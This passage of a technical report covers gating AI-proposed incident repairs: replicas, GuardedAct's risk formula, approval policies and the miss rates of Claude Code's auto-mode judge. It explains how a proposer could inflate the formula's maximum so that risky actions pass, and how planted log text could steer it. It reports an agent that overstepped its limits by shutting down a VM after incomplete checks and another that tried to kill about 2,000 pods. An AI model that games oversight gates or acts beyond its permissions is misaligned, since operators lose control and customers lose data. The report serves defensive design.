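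| | Scanner finding and current configuration only | With facts from the live system |
|---|---|---|
| 25 flaws that depend on the running system | 11 of 99 patches correct (11.1%) | 78 of 100 (78.0%) |
| 6 flaws that do not | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) |

The 88 failures in the first cell were plausible patches that would have passed the scanner, so a clean scan is poor evidence that a security fix is safe to apply. The percentages are less certain, because a program looked for an expected value in each patch instead of observing the patched system and may have marked some working fixes as wrong. Shaikh also chose the mix of flaws, and it is unknown how common each kind is in production.

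Live facts can also mislead. In one group of flaws, they reduced correct patches from eight out of eight to five. Three of the four models used the identifier of a program's image to change which image the service ran, which broke two connections. The facts may also be incomplete. By default, the system records calls over a five-minute window, so it could miss a connection that the shop uses once a night, and a patch could then cut that connection off.

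### The cleanup script

The script that was meant to free space for the checkout service might come down to one line:

```bash
find "/srv/shop/data/$CACHE_NAME" -type f -mtime +7 -delete
```

The model-written code searches a folder for files that nobody has modified for over a week and deletes them. The data folder contains three folders named cache, receipts and uploads. The code relies on the variable CACHE_NAME holding the word "cache".

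The parser accepts the line. So does ShellCheck, a widely used shell script checker, because by default it treats a variable in capitals as set outside the script. The secret and dependency scans find nothing. An engineer then does a dry run on a test machine, replacing "-delete" with "-print" so that the command only lists the files. Every file listed is in the cache folder, so the script appears safe.

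The test machine had loaded the checkout service's settings, which include CACHE_NAME. In production, the program that runs repairs starts each script without those settings, so the variable is empty and the path points to the whole data folder. The command then deletes old receipts and customer uploads along with the cache. Zheng and colleagues found the same empty-variable mistake in agents' deletion commands.

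A different test catches the mistake. The engineer copies the data folder into a sandbox, removes every variable that the script does not set itself, runs the real command and checks that files have disappeared only from the cache folder. The test fails at the first missing receipt. A small repair is to use `${CACHE_NAME:?}` in the script, which makes the shell stop with an error when the variable is missing or empty. A policy rule could have caught the mistake earlier by rejecting any deletion whose path contains an unchecked variable.

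The corrected script passes all these checks but still barely changes the service's memory use. A reproduction test would show this by filling the memory, running the script and reading the memory use again. This test takes more work than a dry run, but if the engineer had run it first, nobody would have spent time making the script safe.

### Where formal proof is practical

Tests cover only some inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input its assumptions allow. Krentsel and colleagues write acceptance as *E(P, R, M) = pass*, where *P* is the program, *R* the written requirements, *M* a model of the environment the program will run in, and *E* the evaluator, which may be a test suite or a proof checker. A sound proof establishes that *P* meets *R* in every situation *M* allows, but not that *R* captures what people want or that *M* matches the real world.

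Both limits would affect a proof about the cleanup script. One requirement is that the script deletes only files whose path begins with the cache folder. Proving this would rule out the empty variable and every other bad value. But folders can contain links to other folders. If *M* leaves out links and a later version of the script follows them, a path that begins with the cache folder can lead to a receipt. The requirement also allows the script to delete cache files that the checkout service is still reading.

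Krentsel and colleagues mention proofs of real systems, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, the IronFleet project on programs that run across several machines, and work at AWS. Proof takes a lot of effort, which is easier to justify for a component that changes slowly and that many others depend on. In the shop, the best candidates are small pieces of code that many repairs use, such as the function that allows or denies an action and the template behind "clear cache". Their requirements fit into a few sentences, and engineers can reuse the proof for every incident. A script written for a single incident is a poor candidate, because stating its requirements and modelling the file system would take far longer than reading and testing it. The checkout service as a whole is also a poor candidate, because its requirements change whenever the shop adds a discount or a payment method.

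## Rehearsing a repair in a copy or simulation of the live system

A repair can pass every test of its own code and still cause problems elsewhere. For example, testing the shop's checkout program by itself won't show whether the database can handle the extra queries that a smaller cache would cause. Engineers can find out by rehearsing the repair in a *replica*, a copy or simulation of production. Some papers call a replica a digital twin.

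### Five kinds of replica

Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, use two kinds of replica to help a network recover from attacks. A *simulation* models only selected aspects of the network, which makes it fast enough to work out which server to restore first. An *emulation* reproduces how the servers function, so the recovery commands can run there before they run for real. Most practical replicas are emulations of some part of production:

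| Replica | What it reproduces | Main cost | Time until it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging copy, a second installation that runs permanently | The real programs and settings, usually with less traffic | A second set of machines | None, unless another team is using it |
| Restored snapshot | The real data as of one moment | Storage for a full copy | Minutes to hours, depending on the amount of data |
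| Database branch | The same data, but stored only once until something changes | Storage for the changes | Under a second to several minutes |
| Replayed traffic | Real customer requests, sent to a copy | Recording the requests and running the copy | As long as the recording, unless engineers speed it up |
| Simulator | Only the effects that its builders modelled | The work of building it | Seconds to minutes |

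These methods work well together. The shop could run checkout in a staging copy, connect it to a branch of the orders database and replay the evening's traffic.

*Preproduction Deploys* (2021), which draws on experience at the online-education company Coursera, describes deploying only the changed service and connecting it to the rest of production. This is very realistic, and many developers can test at once, whereas a clone of the whole system serves one team at a time. However, the tests put unusual loads on production. Coursera launches at most about two new degrees a month, but its tests create hundreds a day. The paper calls the resulting problems minor. The arrangement is unsuitable for a repair that a model has just written, because the repair could change live services before it had passed any checks.

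Database branches have improved most in recent years. A branch behaves like a separate copy of the database but shares all unchanged data with the original. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways to create one. Systems were good at either creating branches or reading from them, but not both. Neon gives each branch its own computer, so reads are fast, but it took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated.

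No system finished all five of the benchmark's workloads, some of which need hundreds of branches. An incident needs only a few, perhaps one for each candidate repair and one left unchanged. Five of the six systems completed the workload closest to incident response, in which an agent looks for the past transaction that caused an error. The agent branches from a known good state, replays the first half of the log and checks for the error. It then repeats the process on whichever half contains the bad transaction, so it needs about ten branches to find one among 1,000.

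PostgreSQL's quick cloning method doesn't work while anyone is connected to the source database, so the shop should clone a standby copy instead of the live database. Dolt runs all branches in one process, and total read speed stopped growing at four branches. If the live database worked this way, a heavy rehearsal could slow down service for customers during the outage. The repair itself can also take a lot of work, even when creating the branch takes little. In *Git4Data* (2026), repairs that rewrote a whole table took about 13 times as much work when the data grew tenfold.

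A company's data is usually in more than one data store, and copies made minutes apart will not match. If the shop copied its payment records after its orders, the order-matching script would report some orders as missing even though they exist in production. *Chronos* (2026) presents a system that branches several data stores together.

### The rehearsal procedure

A rehearsal has five steps:

1. Reproduce the incident in the replica until it shows the same symptoms as production.
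2. Leave one copy alone and confirm that the fault persists there.
3. Apply the repair to another copy, with the same command and permissions as in production.
4. Keep traffic running and watch the services around the repaired one.
5. Undo the repair and check that the earlier state returns.

The replica must contain the defect itself, which in the shop is the enlarged cache limit. If an engineer simulated the failure only by killing the checkout program, a restart would appear to fix the problem completely.

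Some failures need a trigger as well as a defect. Clark and colleagues produced such a failure with a 50-millisecond connection timeout, a limit of 30 retries and a load of 3,000 requests a second. The system runs normally until a brief burst of processor load delays its replies. Requests then time out and retry together, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the burst ends. A replica that reproduced only the faulty settings, without the burst, would look healthy.

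The shop's cache took most of a night to fill, which is too long to wait during an outage. An engineer could start the replica with a nearly full cache, or replay the traffic faster than it arrived. But faster replay puts extra load on the database, which could make a good repair look bad.

The untouched copy is a control. If the fault clears up there too, the rehearsal has not shown that the repair did anything. Doing nothing can also be the best response. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes SWARM, a simulator that ranks responses to network faults. In one example, a cable corrupts about one packet in 100,000. Under the cloud provider's standard guide, operators would disable the cable, which would crowd traffic onto the remaining ones. The slowest 1% of connections would then get at most 3.6 megabits per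 second, compared with 14.2 if the cable were left on. In tests of the most common type of failure, SWARM recommended no action in over 35% of cases.

The third step should rehearse the exact repair rather than a paraphrase of it. If the advisor will run a script through the company's repair software, the rehearsal should run that script through the same software. Otherwise it would miss faults like the empty folder variable in the cleanup script.

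During the fourth step, a cleared alert is weak evidence that the repair worked. Clark and colleagues report that repeatedly restarting programs counts as solving 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, because the alert clears while the defect remains. The shop's engineer should therefore watch the size of the cache, and also test the repair after a restart, as Fu and colleagues do.

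The engineer should compare the repaired copy with the control under the same traffic. *COHORT* (2026), a system that protects networks against attackers, replays the same attack before and after a configuration change and compares how many of the attack's steps succeed. For the shop, the engineer should compare failed payments, the number of new orders and the database's response time. If the smaller cache doubles the response time, the engineer finds out without affecting customers.

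The rehearsal should also test undoing the repair after the system has handled some traffic, because undoing it straight away is easy. Suppose a repair changes the format in which checkout stores orders. After an hour of traffic, the old program may be unable to read the new orders, so reversing the repair would cause a second outage. For the cleanup script, testing the undo would show at once that no command brings the deleted files back.

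A rehearsal also needs a deadline, because customers can't pay while it runs. *From Detection to Action* (2026), on industrial plants, simulates each proposed action from the plant's current faulty state. If it finds no safe plan in time, the plant's safety system takes over. If the shop's rehearsal doesn't finish in time, it must never count as a pass, and the proposal should go to the on-call engineer with whatever the rehearsal has found.

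### Payments, messages and personal data

A replica that can reach the real payment provider can charge real customers. Blocking its outbound connections prevents this, but checkout then cannot complete an order because it cannot reach a provider. Engineers therefore write *stubs*, small programs that stand in for outside services and return prepared responses.

Meta uses its ServiceLab platform to catch drops in performance before release (Chow, Wang and colleagues, *ServiceLab*, 2024). The platform can test a service with requests recorded from production. According to a summary in nowhere null's *Meta ServiceLab* (2025), if the service could affect other production services, its owner must first change it to prevent this, for instance by replacing an interface with a stand-in. The platform doesn't find these effects itself, so if the owner misses one, the test could affect production.

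A stub can also be too permissive. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a stub that ignores the real service's rate limits. The shop's order-matching script might look up 3,000 charges in a minute and get an answer to each, while the real provider would refuse most of the requests. And if the stub reports every charge as paid, the rehearsal will miss the 200 customers who have already had refunds. The stub should return the real status of each charge. It should also sometimes answer slowly, decline a payment, or accept one and then drop the connection, because repairs to payment systems tend to go wrong in such cases.

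Every stub should record the requests it receives. If the record shows 3,000 identical apology emails to one customer, the engineer can stop the repair before any are sent.

Customers' data needs the same protection in a replica as in production, but more people and programs often have access to the replica. Like any sandbox, the replica should hold only the data the task needs. For the cache repair, that is the size and contents of baskets. If a repair depends on customers' identities, they can be replaced with consistent labels, like those used to mask logs, so that charges still match orders.

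Masking can remove a fault that the text itself causes, so the replacement text should keep the original's length and kinds of characters wherever these might matter. If only the real text reproduces the fault, an engineer can rehearse the repair on a few affected records, left unmasked, under the same access rules as production.

The company should delete the copy afterwards and check that the data is gone. Ang and colleagues found that Dolt keeps the full history of its data even for deleted branches, while Neon reclaims the space. Deleting a branch may therefore leave customers' details in storage.

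### How GuardedAct scores an action

Engineers need a way to decide from a rehearsal whether a repair should run. Cai and colleagues, whose five typed actions appear in an earlier section, built GuardedAct, which uses a simulation to score each action. Actions that score high enough run automatically, and the others go to a person.

The simulator contains a small stand-in for each service, and the stand-ins depend on one another in the same way as the real services. Each stand-in replays the last five minutes of its service's telemetry. The simulator then applies the proposed action to one stand-in and calculates how the effects spread over 60 simulated seconds. It uses recorded measurements as input, unlike traffic replay, in which real programs process real requests.

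The first result is the blast radius *B* of an action *a*:

*B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s|a)*

The sum covers every service *s* within three steps of the target in the dependency map. The weight *w(s)* is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability of degradation *p(s|a)* is the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded. A service counts as degraded if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points, or if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer than before. If a database with weight 0.8 is degraded for 15 of the 60 seconds, it adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to *B*.

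The second result is the rollback confidence *RC*:

*RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B<sub>max</sub>) · (1 − r(a))*

*B<sub>max</sub>* is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions in the current incident. Reversibility, *r(a)*, ranges from 0 to 1 and depends only on the type of action. Cai and colleagues set it using 30 hand-labelled recoveries: 0.90 for a configuration rollback, 0.45 for rate limiting (capping how many requests a service accepts), 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining a service and 0.10 for a restart. An action runs automatically if *RC* is at least 0.6, a threshold that operators can change.

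Suppose the shop's advisor proposes three actions with the following invented blast radii. The largest is 0.8, so *B<sub>max</sub>* = 0.8.

| Action | *B* | *r* | Calculation | *RC* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart checkout | 0.8 | 0.10 | 1 − 1 × 0.90 | 0.10 | Goes to a person |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.4 | 0.45 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.55 | 0.725 | Runs automatically |
| Roll back the configuration | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1 − 0.25 × 0.10 | 0.975 | Runs automatically |

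These are sensible decisions. The restart has the widest effects and is the hardest to reverse, so a person should look at it.

### A harmful suggestion can make another one pass

Dividing by the largest *B* among the candidates is a mistake, because each action's score then depends on what else the advisor proposes. Suppose the advisor proposes only a restart, with *B* = 0.3. That is the largest *B*, so the fraction is 1, *RC* is 0.10, and the restart goes to a person. Now the advisor adds a far more damaging action with *B* = 3, such as draining a service that four busy services depend on. The restart's fraction falls to 0.1 and its *RC* rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.91, so it now runs automatically even though its predicted damage hasn't changed.

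The model can therefore influence the gate that checks its proposals, even unintentionally, by listing one wild idea among its candidates. An attacker who can plant text in a log might get the model to add such an idea on purpose. Because *B<sub>max</sub>* covers the whole incident, a terrible idea that the gate has already stopped could still make it easier for later candidates to pass.

The formula also passes every configuration rollback, even one that the simulation predicts will bring down every service, because the fraction can never exceed 1 and the score therefore never falls below 0.90. In the shop, a rollback that also restored the payment provider's old address would run without anyone seeing it.

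Replacing *B<sub>max</sub>* with a constant, such as 1, removes the first problem, because the lone restart then scores 0.73 whatever else is on the list. The three actions in the table score 0.28, 0.78 and 0.98, so the decisions stay the same. A rollback would still pass until its *B* exceeded 4, so the gate also needs an absolute ceiling on *B* for every type of action. Cai and colleagues already have a suitable scale, which labels each action low, medium or high risk by comparing its *B* with 50 past incidents, but their gate formula does not use the labels.

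### What GuardedAct achieved

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network with 30 running components. They created five faults, including a memory leak and a wrong configuration setting, and ran 100 trials of each. They compared GuardedAct with a model that acted directly, a runbook with one fixed action per fault, and the same model restricted to typed actions but without the simulation.

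| | Model acting directly | Fixed runbook | Typed actions only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services degraded by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Rollbacks that worked when needed | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

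The typed actions alone accounted for more than half of the improvement in both damage and recovery. The simulation and the gate accounted for the rest and added about eight seconds per action, a short delay in most outages.

The benefit was large for the memory leak, the fault most like the shop's. When the model acted directly, it degraded 35% of the healthy services because its restart disrupted three other services in turn. GuardedAct kept that figure below 10% for every fault.

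Cai and colleagues do not say what happened to the 35% of actions that went to a person, which makes these results hard to interpret. A trial counted as recovered only if the system was healthy within five minutes, and the average recovery took about one minute. Few engineers could read a proposal, judge it and act on it that quickly.

At a threshold of 0.9, 80% of actions went to a person, yet 65% of trials recovered. If each trial had involved one action, and sending it to a person had counted as a failure, no more than 20% could have recovered. The experiment may have assumed a reviewer who approved good actions almost instantly, in which case the 87.4% figure would partly reflect that assumed reviewer's decisions. Or GuardedAct may have moved on to another action on its list that could run automatically, in which case 87.4% would be a fair measure of automatic repair.

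The damage figure has a similar problem, because an action that never runs can't do any harm. Holding back a random 35% of the typed actions and never running them would have cut damage from 14.2% to about 9.2%. GuardedAct reached 5.2%, so the scores probably do help identify dangerous actions, but less than the headline figures suggest.

Two other results are difficult to reconcile. Removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, which Cai and colleagues attribute to risky actions causing new failures. But lowering the threshold to 0.3, so that only 5% of actions went to a person, raised recovery to 94%. A gate that stops so few actions should perform much like no gate. Until someone explains the difference or repeats the experiment, a company should treat GuardedAct as a reason to try simulation and choose the threshold from its own tests.

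### What a replica leaves out

A simulator that replays telemetry has to rely on its builders' assumptions to calculate the effects of conditions that were never recorded. The shop's telemetry was recorded with the large cache, so it contains no measurements of the database under the extra queries that a small cache would cause. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) makes the general point that a simulator can predict every observed outcome perfectly and still be wrong about actions that nobody took. A copy that runs the real programs does better here because its database has to answer the extra queries.

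The most familiar gap between a copy and the live system is scale. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents, found that test environments often could not match the volume of production traffic. Some systems passed their tests but failed later as usage grew, because nobody had updated the tests. If the shop rehearses its rollback with a tenth of its usual traffic, the database will probably cope with the smaller cache, but the engineer still won't know whether it can cope during the evening rush.

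Concurrency is harder to reproduce because the order-matching script runs alone in a replica. In production, a support worker might refund a customer after the script has checked the charge but before it creates the order. The rehearsal would pass every time, but a handful of customers would have orders created after they had been refunded.

A replica can include only the dependencies that its builders know about. Cai and colleagues assume a complete map of dependencies but acknowledge that real systems may change too fast for the map to be complete. In the shop, an accounting program might read the receipts folder once a month without calling the checkout service. The map would not include that program, so a repair that moved the folder would look harmless in the replica.

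*Field Testing of Software Applications* (2017) reviewed 119 bug reports from three open-source projects and attributed only 30% of the faults to weak testing. The other 70% would have been hard to find in-house, for instance because nobody could reproduce the user's environment. These figures are a rough guide to how much testing outside production can miss. They cover only faults that had already escaped, so they don't show what share of all faults a good replica would catch. The projects included an office suite and programming tools, and results may differ for online services.

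A rehearsal can also fail to expose a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a leak in a new release is filling up the shop's memory, but the advisor blames the cache. An engineer who builds the replica from that diagnosis will enlarge the cache, watch the memory fill up, restore the old limit and see the fault disappear. The repair works only because the engineer gave the replica the fault that the advisor described. A better replica copies the release and settings now running in production, and its memory should grow at the same rate as the live system's. GuardedAct's simulation has a related weakness. An action on the wrong service may disturb nothing, so it gets a good score and runs without helping.

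### How well rehearsals predict production

A company can measure part of a replica's accuracy before an incident. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) describes a way to do this for networks, and the same method would suit the shop. Engineers first choose the measurements that matter, the error they can accept in each, and the rules for discarding failed runs. They then run the same test on the real system and the replica at the same time, and compare the full range of results as well as the averages. The shop might require that the slowest 5% of payments take the same time in both systems, within 10%.

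This comparison covers normal operation. To test how the replica responds to repairs, engineers can repeat past repairs whose results they know. If last month's rollback doubled the load on the database, repeating it in the replica should double the load there too. Software, data and traffic all change, so a replica that passes these tests now may fail them months later.

There is little published evidence on whether rehearsals predict real outcomes. The closest comes from Namyar and colleagues, who tested SWARM's recommendations mainly in an emulated network. Its choice there was within 9% of the best action for common failures and within 29% for more complicated ones. They then created one pair of faults in a physical test network of 12 switches. SWARM picked the best action when the goal was to finish short transfers quickly, and its choice was less than 1% worse than the best when the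 goal was average speed. The slowest transfers took over ten times as long under the worst action as under the best. SWARM needs up to five minutes to choose an action for a network of more than 16,000 servers, which is about as long as the cloud provider allows for a response.

SWARM has an easier task than a gate because it only has to rank the candidates. If it overestimates the damage from every action by half, the ranking stays the same, whereas a gate with a fixed limit needs a roughly correct estimate of the damage. SWARM also has to know the type of failure in advance, and it leaves out temporary effects, such as the packets a switch drops while it reboots. For the shop, these effects include payments lost during a restart.

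Other studies did not run repairs in production. *Adversarial Network Imagination* (2026), which covers telephone networks, keeps every fault and repair inside the simulation. Gao, Li and Hammar report that their system shortened recovery by 15.1% on average compared with leading language models, but they worked with only five servers and three attacks. The figure also reflects a specially trained model and a separate planning method. Cai and colleagues ran the chosen actions on a live test cluster, but they do not report how closely each predicted blast radius matched the actual damage.

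*Chaos Engineering* (2024), a review of research on deliberately breaking systems to test them, concludes that tests before production complement tests in production but cannot replace them. A rehearsal is therefore better at showing that a repair is bad than that it is safe. If a rollback overloads the database in a faithful copy, it will probably do so in production. If the rollback works in the copy, the team still has to introduce it carefully. Recording the predicted and actual effects of every repair takes little effort, and after a few dozen incidents the team would know how far to trust its copy.

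## Deciding which actions may run without human approval

Suppose the shop's advisor proposes a repair at 3 a.m., and the repair passes every test and a rehearsal. Customers can't pay while it waits for an engineer to wake up, but if it runs at once, nobody can stop a mistake that the earlier checks missed. The gate needs a policy for when to run a proposed action, when to ask a person, and when to refuse.

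### Operation, target, evidence and reversibility

The command alone is not enough to choose an outcome. Microsoft's engineers point out that the same operation can be routine on a disposable test machine and catastrophic on one that production depends on. They want to judge each action by its operation, its target and the evidence behind it. Reversibility belongs on the list too, because it determines how much a mistake about the other three can cost. A policy for the shop might look like this:

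| Proposal | Target | Evidence | Can someone undo it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry and configuration history | Checkout | None needed | Nothing to undo | Run |
| Restore the old cache limit | One setting | Memory, configuration history and database load agree, and all are recent | Yes, within minutes | Run |
| Restore the old cache limit | One setting | Database load is unavailable | Yes, within minutes | Ask |
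| Restart one copy of checkout after its payments finish | One copy of three | That copy keeps failing its health check | Mostly, but its cache is lost | Run |
| Restart every copy at once | The whole service | Every copy keeps failing its health check | Not for payments in progress | Ask |
| Roll back the whole configuration file | Checkout and its payment settings | The dry run lists an undeclared change | Yes, but payments fail until then | Refuse |
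| Run the cleanup script | A folder beside the receipts | Any | No | Refuse |
| Delete customer data | Any | Any | No | Refuse |

No evidence can change the outcome in the last row. If a customer asks the shop to erase their data, staff can do it through a separate process. The advisor therefore never needs permission to delete customer data, and its credentials should not include that permission.

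Podala Narasimha also varies the outcome by environment. Changes run automatically in development, run with a notification in staging and need approval in production. Deletions need approval in development and staging and are impossible in production. The outcome also depends on an action's arguments. Changing the number of copies of a service is routine, but setting it to zero switches the service off, so the sample policy forbids that value.

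The same sample policy blocks any action that no rule allows. It has no rule for restarts outside production, so it would block them in development even though the plan is to allow them there. An engineer would soon notice and add the missing rule. If the policy allowed everything by default, a similar gap could let a harmful action run, and nobody would know until it did damage.

What a shared advisor may do must also depend on who is asking. Microsoft's design can restrict the agent according to the user's role, and it never lets users do more through the agent than their own permissions allow. If a support worker at the shop isn't allowed to restart checkout, the advisor must not restart it at their request.

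Some proposals need only a small correction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses besides allowing and denying an action: pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the arguments, defer the action until a condition holds, or roll back its effects. The shop's gate could defer a restart until payments finish, or modify a whole-file rollback so that it restores only the cache limit. A modified proposal is a new proposal, so it has to go through the earlier checks again.

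### A virtual machine shut down after three of five checks

Evidence is the easiest of the four properties to overlook. For example, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent wrongly shut down a virtual machine after the logging service failed following the third of five required safety checks. The agent should have stopped and called a person, but it relied on a remembered case and went ahead.

The shutdown went ahead because the action took a path that the approval policy never intercepted. Microsoft doesn't say whether anyone was using the machine.

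Engineers also reason from past incidents, which can be a good source of ideas. But past incidents cannot replace a check of the machine's current state, because someone may have started using the machine an hour ago.

### Missing or stale evidence

The incident suggests a rule: if required evidence is missing or out of date, the action leaves the automatic path. Software can enforce this by giving every check three possible results, *pass*, *fail* and *unknown*. An action may run automatically only if, for every required check *i*,

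*result(i) = pass* and *age(i) ≤ T(i)*

where *age(i)* is the time since the check and *T(i)* is the longest that its result stays valid. At Microsoft, three checks had passed and two were unknown, so the shutdown would have gone to a person.

The time limits depend on how fast each fact changes. The shop might accept a memory reading for two minutes and a list of service owners for a day. Trusted software should run the checks and record the times, since the advisor can claim that a check passed when it didn't. The software should also compare each fact's age with its limit just before execution, because evidence can expire while a proposal waits.

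Missing data can be mistaken for a sign that the system is healthy. If the telemetry shows no failed payments in the past five minutes, either every payment succeeded or the telemetry has stopped arriving. The check should also require some successful payments in the same period.

The gate can also fail. Tallam's design lets an action proceed only if every applicable control approves it, so a crashed policy engine blocks actions.

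A serious outage often disrupts monitoring as well, so under this rule repairs will wait for human approval just when delay does the most harm. Engineers can reduce the problem by choosing substitutes for the missing monitoring data in advance. For example, if the logging service is down, the gate might accept a health check that another machine makes directly. The advisor must not choose the substitute itself during the incident, which is in effect what Microsoft's agent did when it relied on its memory.

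### Microsoft's current rule and its planned guard

In production, Microsoft's engineers currently let reads run automatically, require human approval for writes, and block deletions. They consider this rule safe but crude, because adding one copy of a service needs the same approval as draining a busy server.

The replacement, a guard still being built, sits outside the agent's reasoning and scores the operation, the target, and whether the evidence is current and confirmed by more than one source. Low-risk actions with current evidence will run, while actions on critical targets or with weak evidence will wait for review. GuardedAct's score has no term for evidence quality.

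The engineers call the guard the least settled part of their design and give no error rates. They write that it already lets an incident start an investigation with nobody present, and that the agent then takes low-risk actions and pauses when it needs a person. They also say every change needs approval, so it is unclear whether the low-risk actions include changes.

### When waiting costs more than the risk

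A company can compare the harm from a mistake with the harm from waiting for review. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *H* the harm if it is, *c* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and *w* the harm from waiting. *H* and *w* must be in the same unit, such as minutes of outage.

If the action runs automatically, the expected cost is *pH*. If a person reviews it first, the shop always pays *w*, and the errors that the reviewer misses still do harm, so the expected cost is *w + p(1 − c)H*. Running automatically costs less when

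*pH < w + p(1 − c)H*, which simplifies to *p·c·H < w*.

The left side is the harm that a review can be expected to prevent. Suppose 2% of the advisor's actions are wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of those, and a review takes 15 minutes:

| | *H* = 60 (an hour of outage) | *H* = 10,000 (about a week) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that review prevents, *p·c·H* | 0.84 | 140 |
| Expected cost of running automatically | 1.2 | 200 |
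| Expected cost with review | 15.36 | 75 |
| Cheaper choice | Run | Review |

The two choices are equally good when *H* is about 1,070 minutes, or 18 hours. *H* is probably well below that for restoring the cache limit, and probably above it for anything that could corrupt orders.

Refusing also extends the outage until an engineer finds another repair. Call the extra time *r*. The gate should refuse when *r* is less than the average loss from either alternative. If the cleanup script's *H* is 10,000, sending it for review loses 75 minutes on average, so refusing the script is better if an engineer can restore the cache limit by hand in 20 minutes.

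The same reasoning explains why a company should block the deletion of customer data instead of asking for approval. If *H* is 1,000,000 minutes, or nearly two years of outage, the expected loss with review is still 6,015 minutes, because the reviewer misses three in ten errors. Blocking the deletion is better unless the alternative repair takes more than four days.

The rule assumes that reviewers never reject a good repair and that a wrong repair does no further harm once someone has caught it. In practice, rejecting a good repair prolongs the outage, which makes automatic execution somewhat more attractive.

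### When *p* is uncertain or *H* is extreme

When errors are mild, the shop needs only a rough estimate of *p*. If *H* is 60, running automatically is cheaper even when 35% of actions are wrong, but if *H* is 10,000, it is cheaper only when *p* is below about 1 in 470. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the shop would need around 1,400 runs without an error. Few companies have that many incidents of one kind, and a new model version would restart the count.

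A single *p* can also mislead because it is an average. The advisor may be reliable on crashes but poor on memory shortages. An attacker who plants text in a log will choose the case the advisor handles worst, so past performance is a poor guide to how it will do under attack.

*H* is also an average, so one rare outcome can dominate it. Suppose that of every 100 wrong changes to a setting, 99 waste 60 minutes each and one corrupts customer data, a harm rated as equal to 1,000,000 minutes. The average is about 10,060 minutes, so these changes should go to review. But a team that had seen only 20 wrong changes would have about an 80% chance of never having seen the data corruption, in which case it would set *H* at 60 minutes.

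A company should also set a ceiling on *H* and refuse any action above it, however small *p* seems, because expected harm is the wrong measure for a loss the company cannot survive. If *p* is 1 in 100,000 and *H* is 1,000,000, the review prevents only 7 minutes of harm on average, so under the formula, the action should run without review. That policy might minimise total harm across thousands of companies, but a company that closes after its first disaster does not benefit from the later savings.

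### Fixed rules and a second model as judge

The gate can apply its policy with fixed rules, a second language model that judges each action, or both. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, engineers can test them, and persuasive wording in a proposal doesn't change the result. They are also fast, with Tallam's test version taking less than ten microseconds per decision. But they cover only what their writers foresaw and, as Podala Narasimha acknowledges, they can't be used to judge whether a permitted restart is wise.

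A model can assess a script that nobody has written a rule for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the company's coding agent tried to kill processes in about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A second model flagged the commands before they ran. But a reviewing model also makes mistakes, and it may miss the same problems as the advisor, especially if both are versions of the same model.

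The shop can combine the fixed rules and the judge by having the rules set the most lenient outcome allowed and letting the judge only make it stricter. The judge could then change "run" to "ask" but never "refuse" to "run". If the judge missed a danger, the shop would be no worse off than with the rules alone.

Either kind of gate should track earlier repair attempts. Podala Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker that hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that raised the alert. In the shop, the first restart might run automatically, but a second within an hour would go to an engineer.

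### Published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented judge is in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with a model's decision. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools on a fixed list and edits to files inside the project run without being judged. The model judges every other action in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

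| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

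The second stage reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through, which suits a coding tool better than a production system. Suppose the same rates applied to the shop's repairs, and every blocked action went to a reviewer. With *H* at 10,000, using the fast filter alone would prevent about 15 minutes of expected harm per action and add about one minute of waiting. With *H* at 60, it would prevent about five seconds of expected harm and add the same wait. The shop should therefore use the fast filter alone for its riskier actions.

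The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds these so that neither the agent's arguments nor text planted in a file can influence the decision. This also prevents the judge from checking most evidence, such as whether a job number came from a query or the agent invented it. A judge like this would have had little basis for stopping Microsoft's VM shutdown, where the important fact was whether the checks had returned an answer.

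Anthropic has since given the judge some facts directly, such as the current state of a code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. A judge that reviews repairs likewise needs trusted software to supply the results of the checks and the time since each one ran.

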